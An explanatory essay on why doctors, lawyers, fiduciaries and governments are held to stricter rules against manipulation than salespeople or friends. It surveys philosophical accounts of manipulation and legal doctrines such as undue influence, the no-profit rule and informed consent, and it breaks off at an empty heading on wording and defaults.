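# Why professionals, fiduciaries and governments are held to stricter rules against manipulation, and whether AI assistants should be

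## What does it mean to hold a role to a stricter rule against manipulation?

Manipulation is influence through trickery, pressure or bypassing a person's judgement, rather than through reasons or force. Friends, relatives and salespeople often do it, and courts mostly don't intervene. Doctors, lawyers, financial advisers, trustees and governments are held to stricter rules. A buyer who signs in haste because a car dealer hurried him is usually bound by the contract, but if his own solicitor hurried him into a deal that benefited the solicitor, a court could well set it aside. Writers on the subject mainly attribute the stricter rules to the loyalty these people owe, the power they have, or the public's need to rely on them without checking. Which explanation is right also affects whether the same rules should bind AI assistants (conversational AI systems that advise people or act for them)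 and the companies that run them.

### What counts as manipulation

There is no generally accepted definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen writes in *An Elusive Concept* (2025) that manipulation is everywhere but poorly understood, and that philosophers lack a broad theory of what the word means and when manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts the existing proposals into three rough groups.

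One family of theories holds that manipulators bypass their target's reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides subliminal advertising, and even that only if it worked the way people imagine. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more useful version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits a shop layout that exploits a bias, but not a teenager nagging for a new phone, since the parents know what is going on. One could stretch "bypassing reason" to include every influence that is not an argument, but then dressing up for a job interview would be manipulation too.

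Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, which can give the target a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation, or lead the target to pay too much attention to something that hardly matters to the choice. Iago does all of this to Othello. Sulking, nagging and peer pressure are hard to fit into this view because they need not involve a trick.

The pressure account handles those cases well. In an early example from 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes it to keep on good terms with him. Nobody has forced or persuaded her. But pure misdirection involves no pressure, and most writers who describe manipulative pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation.

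Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers the cases but doesn't explain why one word should apply to both. Robert Noggle has suggested that each works by getting the target to make a mistake, while Cohen thinks "manipulation" covers a group of cases that resemble one another but share no defining feature. This dispute matters less for people who write rules. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, argues that an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms worth regulating.

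### How wrong it is

Suppose an FBI interrogator could get a captured terrorist to reveal where she has hidden a bomb, but only by playing on her fears. If manipulation is *absolutely* wrong, he must not do it, even if the bomb goes off. Most philosophers reject the absolute view because they find this as hard to accept as Kant's claim that one may never lie. The view is also hard to accept if manipulation is defined broadly, as every influence short of coercion and other than argument, because then nobody could permissibly influence anyone except by arguing with them.

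On the *pro tanto* view, there is always a moral reason against manipulation, though stronger reasons can outweigh it. The interrogator may manipulate, but if he could learn the location honestly, he ought to do that instead. On the *prima facie* view, there is only a presumption against manipulation, and some circumstances cancel it altogether, leaving nothing to regret. The terrorist case might be an example, though misdirection in football is a more convincing one. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She thinks the presumption sometimes lapses, and that where it applies, manipulation is still only pro tanto wrong.

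The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy clearly distinguishes prima facie from pro tanto wrongs, but many writers do not. The textbook chapter *The fiduciary relationship* uses "prima facie" for duties that give way to more important ones, such as a promise to pay for lunch when your spouse has just gone to hospital. This is close to what the encyclopedia means by pro tanto. Patrick Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, calls an act prima facie wrong if it needs an excuse or a justification, which covers both senses. A few philosophers doubt that manipulation is even presumptively wrong. Cohen, who counts much everyday tact as manipulation, thinks it is not even typically bad.

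### Roles, fiduciaries and nudges

A *role duty* is a duty that someone has because of a position and would not have simply as a person. Simmons (2012), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, discusses Michael Hardimon's definition, under which a role duty attaches to an institutional role and takes its content from the role's purpose and its force from the role itself. Friendship is not an institutional role in this sense, although friends owe each other things that strangers do not.

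A *fiduciary* is someone who has discretion over another person's affairs and must use it for that person, the *beneficiary*. A trustee is the standard example. The chapter "The fiduciary relationship" extends the idea to professional advisers generally, from accountants to pharmacists. The professional brings technical knowledge and must aim at what is best for the client, but the client makes the decision. Lawyers tend to use the word more narrowly. The chapter contrasts this relationship with paternalism, in which the expert also aims at the client's good but decides for them. The opposite of a fiduciary relationship is *arm's-length dealing*, in which the parties owe each other no loyalty and each looks after their own interests, as buyers and sellers usually do.

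Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term *nudge* for a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or changing incentives much. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge. So is telling a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than that 10% of patients die, since some evidence suggests that more patients accept the operation when they hear the survival rate. Defenders of nudges answer the charge of manipulation by pointing out that the surgeon has to word the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a packed underground train who cannot avoid bumping into people, but who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not justify choosing it for a purpose. This reply seems right, but it does not show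 that the surgeon's purpose is a bad one, and philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

### One sentence, five speakers

Suppose someone tells you, "Most people in your position sign this week." The statement is true, but it hurries you, and the speaker knows but doesn't mention that people who sign next month do just as well. A seller might say this about a purchase contract, a friend about the lease on a flat, your solicitor about a settlement offer, or your doctor about the consent form for an operation. The tax office might put it in a letter about a repayment plan.

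None of the accounts of manipulation clearly settles whether the words alone are manipulative. The words contain no lie, but they draw attention to a deadline that hardly matters. The pressure is mild, and following the crowd can be either thoughtless or a sensible use of evidence. So any difference we feel between the five cases must come mostly from who is speaking.

*Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell 2025) recounts a similar point that Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant, made about the question "Is the prime minister doing a good job?" A cabinet minister must say yes, an opposition front-bencher must say no, a civil servant must decline to answer, and only the journalist may say what he thinks.

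A rule against manipulation can be stricter for one speaker than for another in at least three ways: more of the speaker's acts count as manipulation, fewer excuses are available, or the speaker must prove that the influence was proper. This division is meant to help the reader and is not an established taxonomy.

Under a stricter rule, more acts count as manipulation. One of Todd's explanations for why wearing cologne on a date does not seem manipulative is that both people know the accepted "rules" of dating and can take precautions. Much the same is true of a seller, because you know he wants the sale and you discount what he tells you. But you go to your solicitor for advice you don't have to discount. If she tells you, truthfully, that most people sign this week, you take it as advice and conclude that signing now is better for you, which she knows is untrue. You are misled because you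 trusted her to select the facts on your behalf. The same applies to a doctor and, to a lesser degree, to the tax office, whose letter you might also read as a veiled threat.

Todd also suspects that we hesitate to call a tactic manipulative when it doesn't rely on special knowledge of the target. The seller's line would work on anyone, but your doctor knows that you are frightened, and your friend knows that you hate to be the odd one out.

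Much of the difference between the solicitor and the seller can be explained by a single rule, "do not mislead", which applies to everyone but which the solicitor breaks more easily because her client relies on her. To that extent, she is not held to a stricter rule. But a rule that forbids her to hurry her client, even when the client sees through it and forms no false belief, does hold her to more than the seller. Professional rules are often like this because they prohibit conduct whether or not it deceives anyone.

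**Fewer excuses work under a stricter rule.** Suppose all five have manipulated you. The seller could say that he has a living to make, and many people would accept that up to a point. Your friend could say that you had dithered for a year over a flat you loved. Your doctor could say that the operation was good for you, but that excuse fails even though the patient's good is a doctor's whole purpose, at least if *The fiduciary relationship* is right that paternalism towards competent adults who come for help is normally unethical.

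Russell offers a way to make sense of this, though he writes about roles in general, not manipulation. On his "filtering" model, a role removes certain reasons from consideration, however weighty they are. His example is Linda Keen, who headed Canada's nuclear safety regulator in 2007, when the Chalk River reactor shut down and hospitals began to run short of medical isotopes. Keen refused to let the reactor restart without earthquake-safe backup power for its cooling pumps. She held that her office had no authority to consider the isotopes, not that they mattered less. She also held that Parliament, which had that authority, was entitled to overrule her, and it did. Similarly, a solicitor's monthly billing target might be a real consideration, but she may not count it at all when she advises a client.

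On the rival "balancing" model, which Arthur Applbaum and David Luban defend, a role is one more source of reasons to weigh. If they are right, "fewer excuses" is a loose way of saying that the professional needs a stronger excuse than the seller does, and no excuse is ever ruled out entirely. Only the filtering model explains why a professional body might sensibly adopt a rule with no exceptions while agreeing that manipulation is merely pro tanto wrong. A defender of balancing could support such a rule only as a rule of thumb that the professional should break when the stakes are high enough.

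A role can also loosen the rules for its holder. Russell discusses two American defence lawyers who kept secret where their client had hidden his victims' bodies, and a fictional tobacco lobbyist whose job lets him mislead by clever evasion. So whether a professional is held to a stricter rule depends on the role, and probably on whom the professional is talking to.

**A stricter rule can shift the burden of proof.** Normally the person who complains of manipulation has to show that it happened. A rule can instead require the influencer to show that the other person understood the choice and made it freely. English courts do something similar when they presume undue influence. This differs from the view that manipulation is prima facie wrong, which concerns acts already agreed to be manipulation, because the burden of proof here concerns whether any manipulation took place. In our example,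 shifting the burden could decide the outcome, since nobody else was in the room and six months later you and the solicitor remember the conversation differently. You lose if the burden is yours, but if it is hers, she needs a note showing that she told you waiting was safe.

A role can be strict in one of these ways without being strict in the others, and friendship is the clearest example. Emma Duncan (2025) argues in *I Thought We Were Friends!* that care, vulnerability and trust shape what influence is appropriate between friends, even when the influence consists of good reasons. In her example, Alex tries to keep Phelipé from going to a party the night before an exam by listing his past lapses of self-control. Alex's points are true and relevant, but one can still feel that something has gone wrong. Friends may therefore face more complaints than strangers, but we readily forgive them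 when they meant well, and we don't expect them to keep notes.

### Why the relationship might matter

Patricia Greenspan's *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003) gives the simplest reason to expect different standards for different speakers. She thinks the main complaint against manipulators is that they take more than a fair share of power over another person's choice, and so make the terms of the exchange unfair, much as price-fixing does. The usual diagnosis is that they take away freedom. But when Tom Sawyer feigns delight in whitewashing a fence until his friends pay to do it for him, they keep their options and know what whitewashing is. They just don't know that Tom has set up the situation.

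People enter different relationships on different terms, so a tactic that breaches one relationship can be appropriate in another. We let a teacher feign uncritical enthusiasm for her subject because motivating students is part of what we want from her, and we expect a friend to steer our thoughts when we are low. Greenspan calls this kind of permission to manipulate "role-related", and adds a "compensatory" kind for subordinates whom unfair arrangements prevent from acting openly. Professionals can rarely claim the compensatory kind, because they usually hold the stronger position.

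Her view leads to roughly the verdicts that most people would expect for the five speakers. The seller's terms allow sales talk, within limits. A client partly relies on her solicitor's judgement, on the understanding that he will use it for her benefit, and he breaks that understanding when he uses that reliance to hurry her. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, so she would trace the difference to the client's rights against the solicitor.

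If the terms of a relationship decide which manipulation is allowed, customers in a trade where everyone deceives seem to have no grounds for complaint, because the customary terms permit deception. Greenspan answers that the terms must be fair, and she objects when one side keeps them from being discussed. One of her examples is a boss who presents each unpleasant task as a favour by mentioning a worse one, and whose employees cannot openly dispute the description. But this answer depends less on the terms themselves than on what makes them fair. She also leaves open who has the authority to license manipulation of third parties, and when considerations such as efficiency may override fairness. Her account therefore gives a reason to expect a doctor's terms to differ from a seller's, but does not yet explain why the doctor's should be stricter.

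## How does the law treat persuasion inside a relationship of trust?

A stranger who sells you a car generally has no duty to advise you whether to buy it. He can praise it extravagantly and not mention the cheaper one down the road, as long as he doesn't lie about the mileage or threaten you. American courts take much the same approach. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California Court of Appeal case, Justice Fleming gave the examples of a woman who buys an unfashionable dress because the saleswoman "used all her wiles", and a man who buys desert land because the seller talked as if it would become another Palm Springs. Both are bound by their purchases. Marshall Haughey gives the usual reason in *The Fiduciary Explanation for Presumed Undue Influence*. When two people bargain, each is openly looking after himself, so courts mostly let them get the best terms they can.

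The bans on lies and threats are narrower than they sound. To win a fraud claim in California, a buyer has to show that the seller knowingly said something false and meant the buyer to rely on it, and that the buyer justifiably did so and suffered a loss as a result. A threat counts as duress only if it is unlawful, and threatening legal action is lawful unless you know your claim is false. A good deal of pressure involves neither a lie nor an unlawful threat. Some of it falls under the doctrine of undue influence, which lets a court set aside a transaction.

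### Actual undue influence

English judges developed the doctrine of undue influence in the courts of equity, which gave relief where the common law was too narrow. Duress at common law originally meant little more than physical violence. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the leading modern case, Lord Nicholls explained in the House of Lords that judges in equity ask how a person came to agree. Influence is undue if it would be unfair to treat the resulting consent as an expression of that person's free will. He thought it impossible to be more precise because people gain and use influence in too many different ways.

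Lord Nicholls distinguished two forms of undue influence. In the first, *actual* undue influence, one person puts improper pressure on another, such as an unlawful threat. The victim has to prove the pressure, but not that there was a special relationship or that the deal was a bad one.

The American case of Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, shows what such pressure can look like. In June 1964 police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, and he resigned the next day. The charges were dismissed in July, but the school district refused to take him back. According to his complaint, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the superintendent and the principal came to his apartment. They told him that they had his best interests at heart, that there was no time to see a lawyer, and that if he didn't resign immediately, the district would fire him and publicise the arrest.

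The court found no duress in this, because the officials had a legal right, and in fact a duty, to start dismissal proceedings. Nor had Odorizzi properly alleged fraud. He had no confidential relationship with his employer either, since people negotiating the end of a job are expected to look after themselves. But he did have a claim for undue influence, which Fleming described as persuasion that overcomes the will "without convincing the judgment". It requires a mismatch between a susceptible person and the force applied to him. Fleming listed seven signs of excessive pressure:

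- raising the matter at an unusual time
- closing it in an unusual place
- demanding that it be finished at once
- dwelling on the dangers of delay
- sending several persuaders against one person
- the absence of any adviser on the weaker side
- saying that there is no time to consult one

No single sign is enough, but several together may be. Fleming wrote that Odorizzi would hardly have had a complaint if the superintendent had called him into the office a day or two later, explained the same options, and let him consult a lawyer and sleep on it. The court decided only that Odorizzi's story deserved a trial, not whether it was true.

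Under this test, a car dealer who wants you to sign this week faces little legal risk, because he shows only one or perhaps two of the signs and you can go home and think about it.

Section 177 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, defines undue influence more broadly. It covers unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or who is justified by their relation to the persuader in assuming that the persuader will not act against their welfare. Odorizzi could rely only on domination. A client could rely on the relation alone, so her solicitor might persuade her unfairly with much less pressure than the school officials used. California has since adopted a statutory definition, quoted in Gold's *What Constitutes Undue Influence In California?*, which also requires that the persuasion "results in inequity".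 English law has no such requirement, although in practice people seldom sue over transactions that did them no harm.

### Presumed undue influence

The second English form requires no evidence of pressure. Its classic case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887; recounted in Allen 2022). In 1868 a clergyman introduced Miss Allcard, then 26, to an Anglican sisterhood, the Sisters of the Poor. She joined, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave Miss Skinner, the head of the sisterhood, much of what she had inherited from her father. She left in 1879 and sued for the money in 1885. The Court of Appeal accepted that Miss Skinner had put no improper pressure on her and had not kept the gifts for herself. But the rules barred a sister from seeking outside advice without her superior's consent, and nobody independent had told Miss Allcard that her vows did not legally oblige her to give anything. The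 court held that she could have recovered the stock Miss Skinner still held if she had sued in time, but she lost because two of the three judges thought she had waited too long.

When someone makes a gift within a relationship of trust, judges require the recipient to prove that he did not use his influence to get it, even without proof of pressure. Lord Justice Lindley explained that people in such relationships need protection from influence that they could never prove. Lord Justice Ward later quoted the passage in the Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002).

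A claimant today first has to establish influence, which the law presumes in some relationships. The House of Lords gave the examples of parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. They did not include religious advisers, but the judges in *Allcard* presumed influence from the religious relationship. A solicitor cannot rebut the presumption of influence by showing that the client distrusted him. Outside these relationships, the claimant has to prove that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that he had gained some ascendancy over her. The presumption covers a parent's influence over a child who is still under parental control, but not a grown son's influence over his elderly mother. In *De Wind v Wedge* (2008), a daughter challenged an alleged gift from her mother to her brother. The High Court judge therefore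 required her to prove a relationship of influence, although the brother held a power of attorney to sell the mother's house.

Husbands and wives are not on the list. Judges knew that a husband can have great influence over his wife, but they saw nothing strange in her making him a large gift out of affection. Few people would make a similar gift to their doctor. So the list covers relationships in which one person depends on another and has no ordinary reason to give that person much, not simply those with the most influence.

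The burden of proof shifts only if there is influence and the transaction calls for an explanation. In Lindley's version of the second condition, the gift must be too large to put down to friendship, family, charity or other ordinary motives. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to suspect every birthday present to a parent, or every agreement to pay a solicitor's reasonable fee. Judges used to ask whether the transaction was to the claimant's "manifest disadvantage", but the House of Lords dropped the phrase because it caused so much trouble in cases about wives guaranteeing their husbands' debts. The more a transaction disadvantages the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

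Once both conditions are met, the person who benefited has to show that the other acted only after "full, free and informed thought". Showing that she understood the gift and meant to make it isn't enough, because she might still have lacked the independence to refuse. The most obvious proof is that a qualified outsider explained the nature and effect of the gift to her beforehand. According to a note on Etridge's case in the Estates Gazette, the adviser does not have to approve of the transaction. Even if she received advice, a court can find that she was acting under the other person's influence.

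### One gift, a neighbour and a solicitor

Suppose a 78-year-old widow with £200,000 in savings gives £80,000 to the man next door. She dies a year later, and her children want the money back.

If the neighbour only mowed her lawn and chatted over the fence, those challenging the gift will probably fail. People are allowed to make generous gifts to their neighbours, even foolish ones. The challengers have to prove either that he pressured her or that she relied on him in a way that gave him influence. The size of the gift is some evidence, but without a relationship of trust it does not shift the burden of proof to him.

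Suppose he also paid her bills, dealt with her bank and was the person she asked about money. The children can prove a relationship of trust, and friendship doesn't easily explain a gift of 40% of her savings. He then has to show that she decided freely and knew what the gift would do to her finances. If he can't, the gift fails, even if he never asked for money.

This is roughly what happened in *Hammond v Osborn*. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, had come to depend on his neighbour Susan Osborn, who shopped for him, cooked for him and could draw on his bank account. He offered her his investments several times, and in 1999 she accepted. They came to £297,005, almost 92% of his liquid assets, and cashing them in would have left him owing nearly £50,000 in tax. The trial judge found that the idea was Pritler's own and that Osborn had put no pressure on him. But she never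 told him how much he was giving her, what he would have left, or that he might owe tax, and nobody else advised him. The Court of Appeal set the gift aside.

Suppose instead that the widow gave the £80,000 to her solicitor. The children have to prove that he was her solicitor, but not that she trusted him. The gift must still be one that calls for an explanation. A gift of £80,000 does, though a bottle of whisky at Christmas would not, and it is harder for a solicitor to explain such a gift by saying that they were friends. His best defence is that he sent her to another firm, which told her what the gift would cost her, and that she then chose freely to go ahead. If he drew up the papers himself and assured her that all was in order, he will almost certainly lose.

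The solicitor is therefore worse off than the neighbour mainly at the first step, because the claimant does not have to prove that the solicitor was trusted. A neighbour who has in effect become the widow's financial adviser faces much the same demand for proof. To that extent, the law of undue influence regulates relationships of trust whether or not the trusted person is a professional.

### When the bank is a third party

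In most of the appeals in *Etridge*, a wife had mortgaged her share of the home to secure her husband's business debts. When the bank tried to enforce the mortgage, she said that he had got her signature by undue influence. The court had to decide whether the bank should lose its security even though it had not influenced anybody.

The House of Lords answered that it can, if it fails to take precautions. A bank is "put on inquiry" when a wife agrees to act as surety for her husband, meaning that she will be liable if he doesn't pay what he owes. The same applies when a husband acts as surety for his wife, and to unmarried couples if the bank knows about the relationship. The bank must then take reasonable steps to make sure that the wife understands what the transaction could cost her, but despite the phrase, it doesn't have to inquire into the marriage. Banks normally meet this duty by getting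 written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her that he has explained the transaction to her.

Counsel for the wives argued that this advice was often perfunctory and the whole system "a charade", but Lord Nicholls refused to make solicitors certify that nobody had pressured the wife. He thought the questioning would be intrusive and expensive, many wives would resent it, and solicitors would usually lack the information to do it properly. This is a reasonable compromise, but it does much more to protect a wife whose husband has misled her than one whose husband has worn her down, who may understand the risk completely and still feel unable to say no. Lord Bingham thought the precautions would virtually eliminate the risk that the wife had been misled, but only reduce the risk that she had been coerced.

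The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) settled how the law treats a couple's loan that is partly for them both and partly to pay one partner's debts. In 2013 Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner, Mr Bishop, remortgaged their home for £384,000. The bank believed that most of the money was for a joint purchase and an existing mortgage, but it knew that £39,500 would clear his car loan and credit card. The trial judge found that Bishop had unduly influenced her. But three courts held that the bank was not on inquiry, because the loan looked like a joint one. The Court of Appeal considered the loan as a whole and asked, as a matter of "fact and degree", whether it was for his purposes or their joint purposes.

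The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this test. If a bank can see that more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan will pay one borrower's own debts, it is on inquiry and must take the usual precautions. Here that part was about a tenth of the loan. Lady Simler reasoned that guaranteeing a partner's debts for nothing carries the same risk whether or not the partners also borrow jointly, and that lenders need a rule they can apply from the paperwork. The decision makes more lenders responsible for guarding against undue influence but doesn't change what counts as undue influence.

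### The rule against profiting

Undue influence still requires a transaction that the weaker party entered into. Fiduciaries also may not make an unauthorised profit from their position or put themselves in an unauthorised conflict of interest. Haughey describes this as strict liability. The fiduciary is liable even if they meant well and the beneficiary lost nothing, and the only defence is the beneficiary's informed consent. A solicitor may charge her agreed fee because the client has authorised it.

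The best-known American example is *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928), decided by New York's highest court. Walter Salmon had a twenty-year lease on a hotel. Morton Meinhard put up half the money in return for a share of the profits, and Salmon ran the business. A few months before the lease ended, the landowner offered Salmon a much larger lease covering the site and neighbouring land. Salmon took it through a company he controlled and told Meinhard only after the deal was done. Salmon could argue that the old venture was about to end and that he had promised Meinhard nothing beyond it. Chief Judge Cardozo, writing for a four-to-three majority, did not accuse Salmon of deliberate fraud, but held that he owed Meinhard more than the honesty expected in ordinary business dealings. Salmon's silence had denied Meinhard any chance to compete for the new lease. The court awarded Meinhard a share of nearly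 half in it.

Salmon hadn't manipulated Meinhard in any ordinary sense, and on most accounts he hadn't influenced him at all. Between strangers, keeping quiet about a good opportunity is normal business conduct. The no-profit rule is therefore much broader than a rule against manipulation. It removes the reward for manipulation without requiring a court to find out whether any took place. Haughey defends this strictness by arguing that professionals can easily invent respectable explanations afterwards, and that a wrong that is hard to detect needs a stronger deterrent. But the rule also makes some honest people give up gains that harmed nobody.

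Not every judge ignores motives. In the Canadian Supreme Court's *Geffen v Goodman Estate* (1991), Justice Wilson thought that influence by a trusted person, even undue influence, was not wrong in itself, and that it depended on what the person was trying to achieve. Haughey finds this disturbing because it invites an adviser to defend himself by saying, as the officials in Odorizzi's apartment did, that he had the client's interests at heart.

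### Wrongdoing or policing?

Lawyers disagree about what a court is doing when it sets aside a gift on the basis of the presumption of undue influence. One view, which the House of Lords took in 2001, is that the court has inferred wrongdoing from indirect evidence. Lord Nicholls said that proof of trust, together with a transaction that calls for explanation, is evidence that the defendant abused his influence, and that a claimant who wins this way has proved undue influence. He compared this to the way courts infer negligence from certain accidents.

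On the rival view, the court is policing a kind of relationship, and the defendant may have done nothing wrong. Lord Justice Cotton said in *Allcard* that the court acts on grounds of public policy, not because the recipient has committed "any wrongful act". A later decision, *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, followed him, according to the Estates Gazette's summary. In a 1987 judgment that the High Court quoted in *De Wind*, Lord Justice Nourse said that in cases of trust, undue influence "need not be proved and may never have occurred". He also gave the main judgment in *Hammond*, as Sir Martin Nourse.

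The two views give different answers when the defendant convinces the court that she behaved properly. If the presumption is a way of proving wrongdoing, she should win. Mrs Osborn's lawyer argued this, but the Court of Appeal said that even unimpeachable conduct would be no defence. It did not think hers had been unimpeachable, since she had lied to the family's solicitors about Pritler's papers after his death. Haughey concludes that *Hammond* is right and *Etridge* "unsustainable". He thinks presumed undue influence is the no-profit rule applied to people whose judgement others rely on.

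Haughey argues that if trusted people may not take unauthorised benefits, a claimant should not have to show that the transaction calls for explanation, and even a small gift should raise the presumption. He replies to Lord Nicholls that any line between small and large gifts is arbitrary, that a parent can extort a Christmas gift too, and that hardly anyone would sue over a small gift. Those points may be true, but a rule that puts parents under suspicion for accepting birthday presents still doesn't explain well what was wrong with the £297,005 gift to Mrs Osborn. He says ordinary legal fees are different because client and solicitor agree them before the relationship of trust begins. That works for a fee agreed at a first appointment but not for one agreed halfway through a case. In one dispute that reached the California Supreme Court, a lawyer had made his contract while already acting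 for the clients, and the trial court found undue influence because the relationship existed and he had gained by the contract.

Mindy Chen-Wishart narrows the disagreement by suggesting that all undue influence is a failure to protect the other person's interests as the relationship requires. Presumed cases are then typically about what the defendant failed to do. Haughey rejects this account, objecting that a trusted person can also abuse the trust actively. That is true, but it seems to me an objection to the label "omission" more than to the duty to protect.

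That fits *Hammond* well. Mrs Osborn did nothing to Pritler, but she let a sick man who relied on her give away nearly everything without telling him the amount or suggesting that he get advice. If that counts as a wrong, the two views differ only over a defendant who did all she could for the donor and still cannot prove that he decided independently. Under *Hammond* she loses the gift, and only the policing view can explain why. Such defendants must be rare, though, because one who did all she could would have sent the donor to an independent adviser, and could then usually prove that his decision was independent.

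## How far may a clinician steer a patient's choice?

A court can order someone to return a gift, but it can't undo an operation, so the rules for doctors mostly concern the conversation before treatment. A doctor normally needs the patient's informed consent, which means that the patient agrees to a particular treatment knowing what it involves and what the alternatives are.

### Why manipulated consent is defective

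*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp with Nancy King, gives an influential account of consent as a kind of authorisation. A surgeon may operate because the patient has authorised it. Patients authorise an operation autonomously if they act intentionally, understand what they are agreeing to, and are not controlled by someone else. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. Faden and Beauchamp require each to be substantial rather than complete, since no patient understands everything about an operation or decides free of all influence.

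Manipulation can undermine either condition. If a doctor leaves out a risk to get a patient to agree, the patient doesn't understand what she has agreed to. The intimidated patient in the example may understand the drug well, but her doctor partly controls the decision. In both cases, the patient has signed without giving the authorisation that her signature is supposed to record.

Medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Faden and Beauchamp hold that some manipulation does not, because flattery that a patient could easily resist leaves her in control.

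### What a doctor has to disclose

For thirty years, British law usually protected doctors who did not tell a patient about a risk if a responsible body of medical opinion would also have withheld it. The UK Supreme Court replaced this rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

Nadine Montgomery, who was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and in 9–10% of their vaginal deliveries the baby's shoulders get stuck. Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention the risk, because doctors can usually free the shoulders and the chance of grave harm to the baby was small. She also thought that if she told diabetic patients about it, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which in her view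 was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes and was born with cerebral palsy.

The Scottish courts found that McLellan had not been negligent, since other doctors would have done the same. They also held that Montgomery had expressed concern but had not asked about specific risks. The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed reasoned that it takes medical skill to know the risks, but that the patient should decide which to run, and her reasons may not be medical. They also thought it perverse to protect only patients who already know enough to ask the right question.

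A doctor must now take reasonable care to ensure the patient knows about any *material* risk of the recommended treatment, and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material can't be decided by its percentage alone. The judges accepted that consultations are short and that the rule might make litigation less predictable, but thought hurried doctors were among those who most needed a legal duty to stop and talk.

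The judges kept a narrow *therapeutic exception*. A doctor may withhold a risk if he reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. The idea goes back to the Hippocratic writings, which advise doctors to reveal nothing about a patient's future condition because many patients have taken a turn for the worse after hearing it. If courts read the exception broadly, little would remain of the duty to disclose, so the judges added that a doctor may not use it to prevent a choice he thinks is bad for the patient. It covers harm done by the news itself, and therefore did not cover McLellan's worry about what women would do once they had heard it.

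McLellan told no lies and seems to have put no pressure on anyone. She left out a fact because it would have changed Montgomery's decision. Many philosophers would call that manipulation, though the court did not need to use the term. A negligence claim requires carelessness and a resulting injury. McLellan helped Montgomery prove the second part by testifying that Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean had she known. If the birth had gone well, Montgomery would have had no claim for damages, however badly McLellan had treated her as a decision-maker.

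English law presumes undue influence when a patient makes her doctor a large gift, but not when she accepts the treatment he recommends. This is sensible, since she came for a recommendation, but it means that a patient who suspects her doctor steered her usually has to prove it.

The American Medical Association (AMA) goes further than the British judges in some respects. Its *Informed Consent* (2024) tells doctors to explain the burdens, risks and expected benefits of all options, including no treatment, and to record the conversation. The AMA also dropped its own version of the therapeutic exception in 2006, as Relias Media's *AMA rejects therapeutic privilege, advises giving patients full story* reported. Under the AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022), a doctor may withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent only in an emergency in which she cannot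 decide. A patient may ask not to be told. The doctor may also break bad news in stages, but must have a definite plan for telling her the rest.

### Placebos and psychotherapy

A placebo is a substance that the doctor believes has no specific effect on the patient's condition. The AMA does not allow doctors to influence a patient by secretly giving her one, even for her own good. An early version of this rule drew the objection that telling patients "would nullify the placebo effect", according to Relias Media's *Placebo therapy without patient consent unethical*. The AMA now says that a patient can agree in general to receive a placebo without learning which pill it is or exactly when she will get it. This preserves at least some of the effect, and the patient knows what kind of influence she has accepted. The doctor may not prescribe a placebo just to quieten a difficult patient.

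The AMA's rule on placebos depends on what the doctor believes. A doctor who sincerely believes that vitamins cure tiredness can prescribe them without comment, but a more sceptical colleague who prescribes the same vitamins has to explain what she is doing. It seems odd to give the better-informed doctor the stricter duty. Anne Barnhill's *Clinical Use of Placebos* (2012) compares the rule with a stricter policy, under which doctors would defer to the medical consensus about which treatments have a specific effect.

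Many doctors did not follow the rule. amednews (2012) reprinted figures from a survey of American internists and rheumatologists that the BMJ published in 2008, two years after the AMA adopted its policy. Only 5% of doctors described placebo treatments to patients as placebos. The most common description, used by 68%, was a medicine not typically used for the patient's condition that might help. This was often literally true, since the doctors mostly used painkillers and vitamins and rarely sugar pills, but it could still mislead patients.

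Psychotherapists face a much blunter rule about sex. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids psychologists to exploit their clients, and to have sex with current clients or with former ones for at least two years after therapy ends. After that it allows such relationships only in the most unusual circumstances, and the psychologist has to show that there was no exploitation. Having hinted at a later relationship during the therapy counts against the psychologist. The AMA's *Opinions on Professional Self-Regulation*, which the association offers as ethical guidance and not as law, include a less detailed opinion on sexual relationships between doctors and patients.

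This rule is in one respect stricter than the no-profit rule for fiduciaries. A trustee can keep a profit if the beneficiary gives informed consent, but a therapist cannot defend himself by saying that his patient agreed. A patient may tell her therapist things she has told nobody else and become strongly attached to him as a result. Her agreement could easily be a product of the treatment, and a disciplinary board would struggle to find out whether it was.

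### Experiments with wording and defaults

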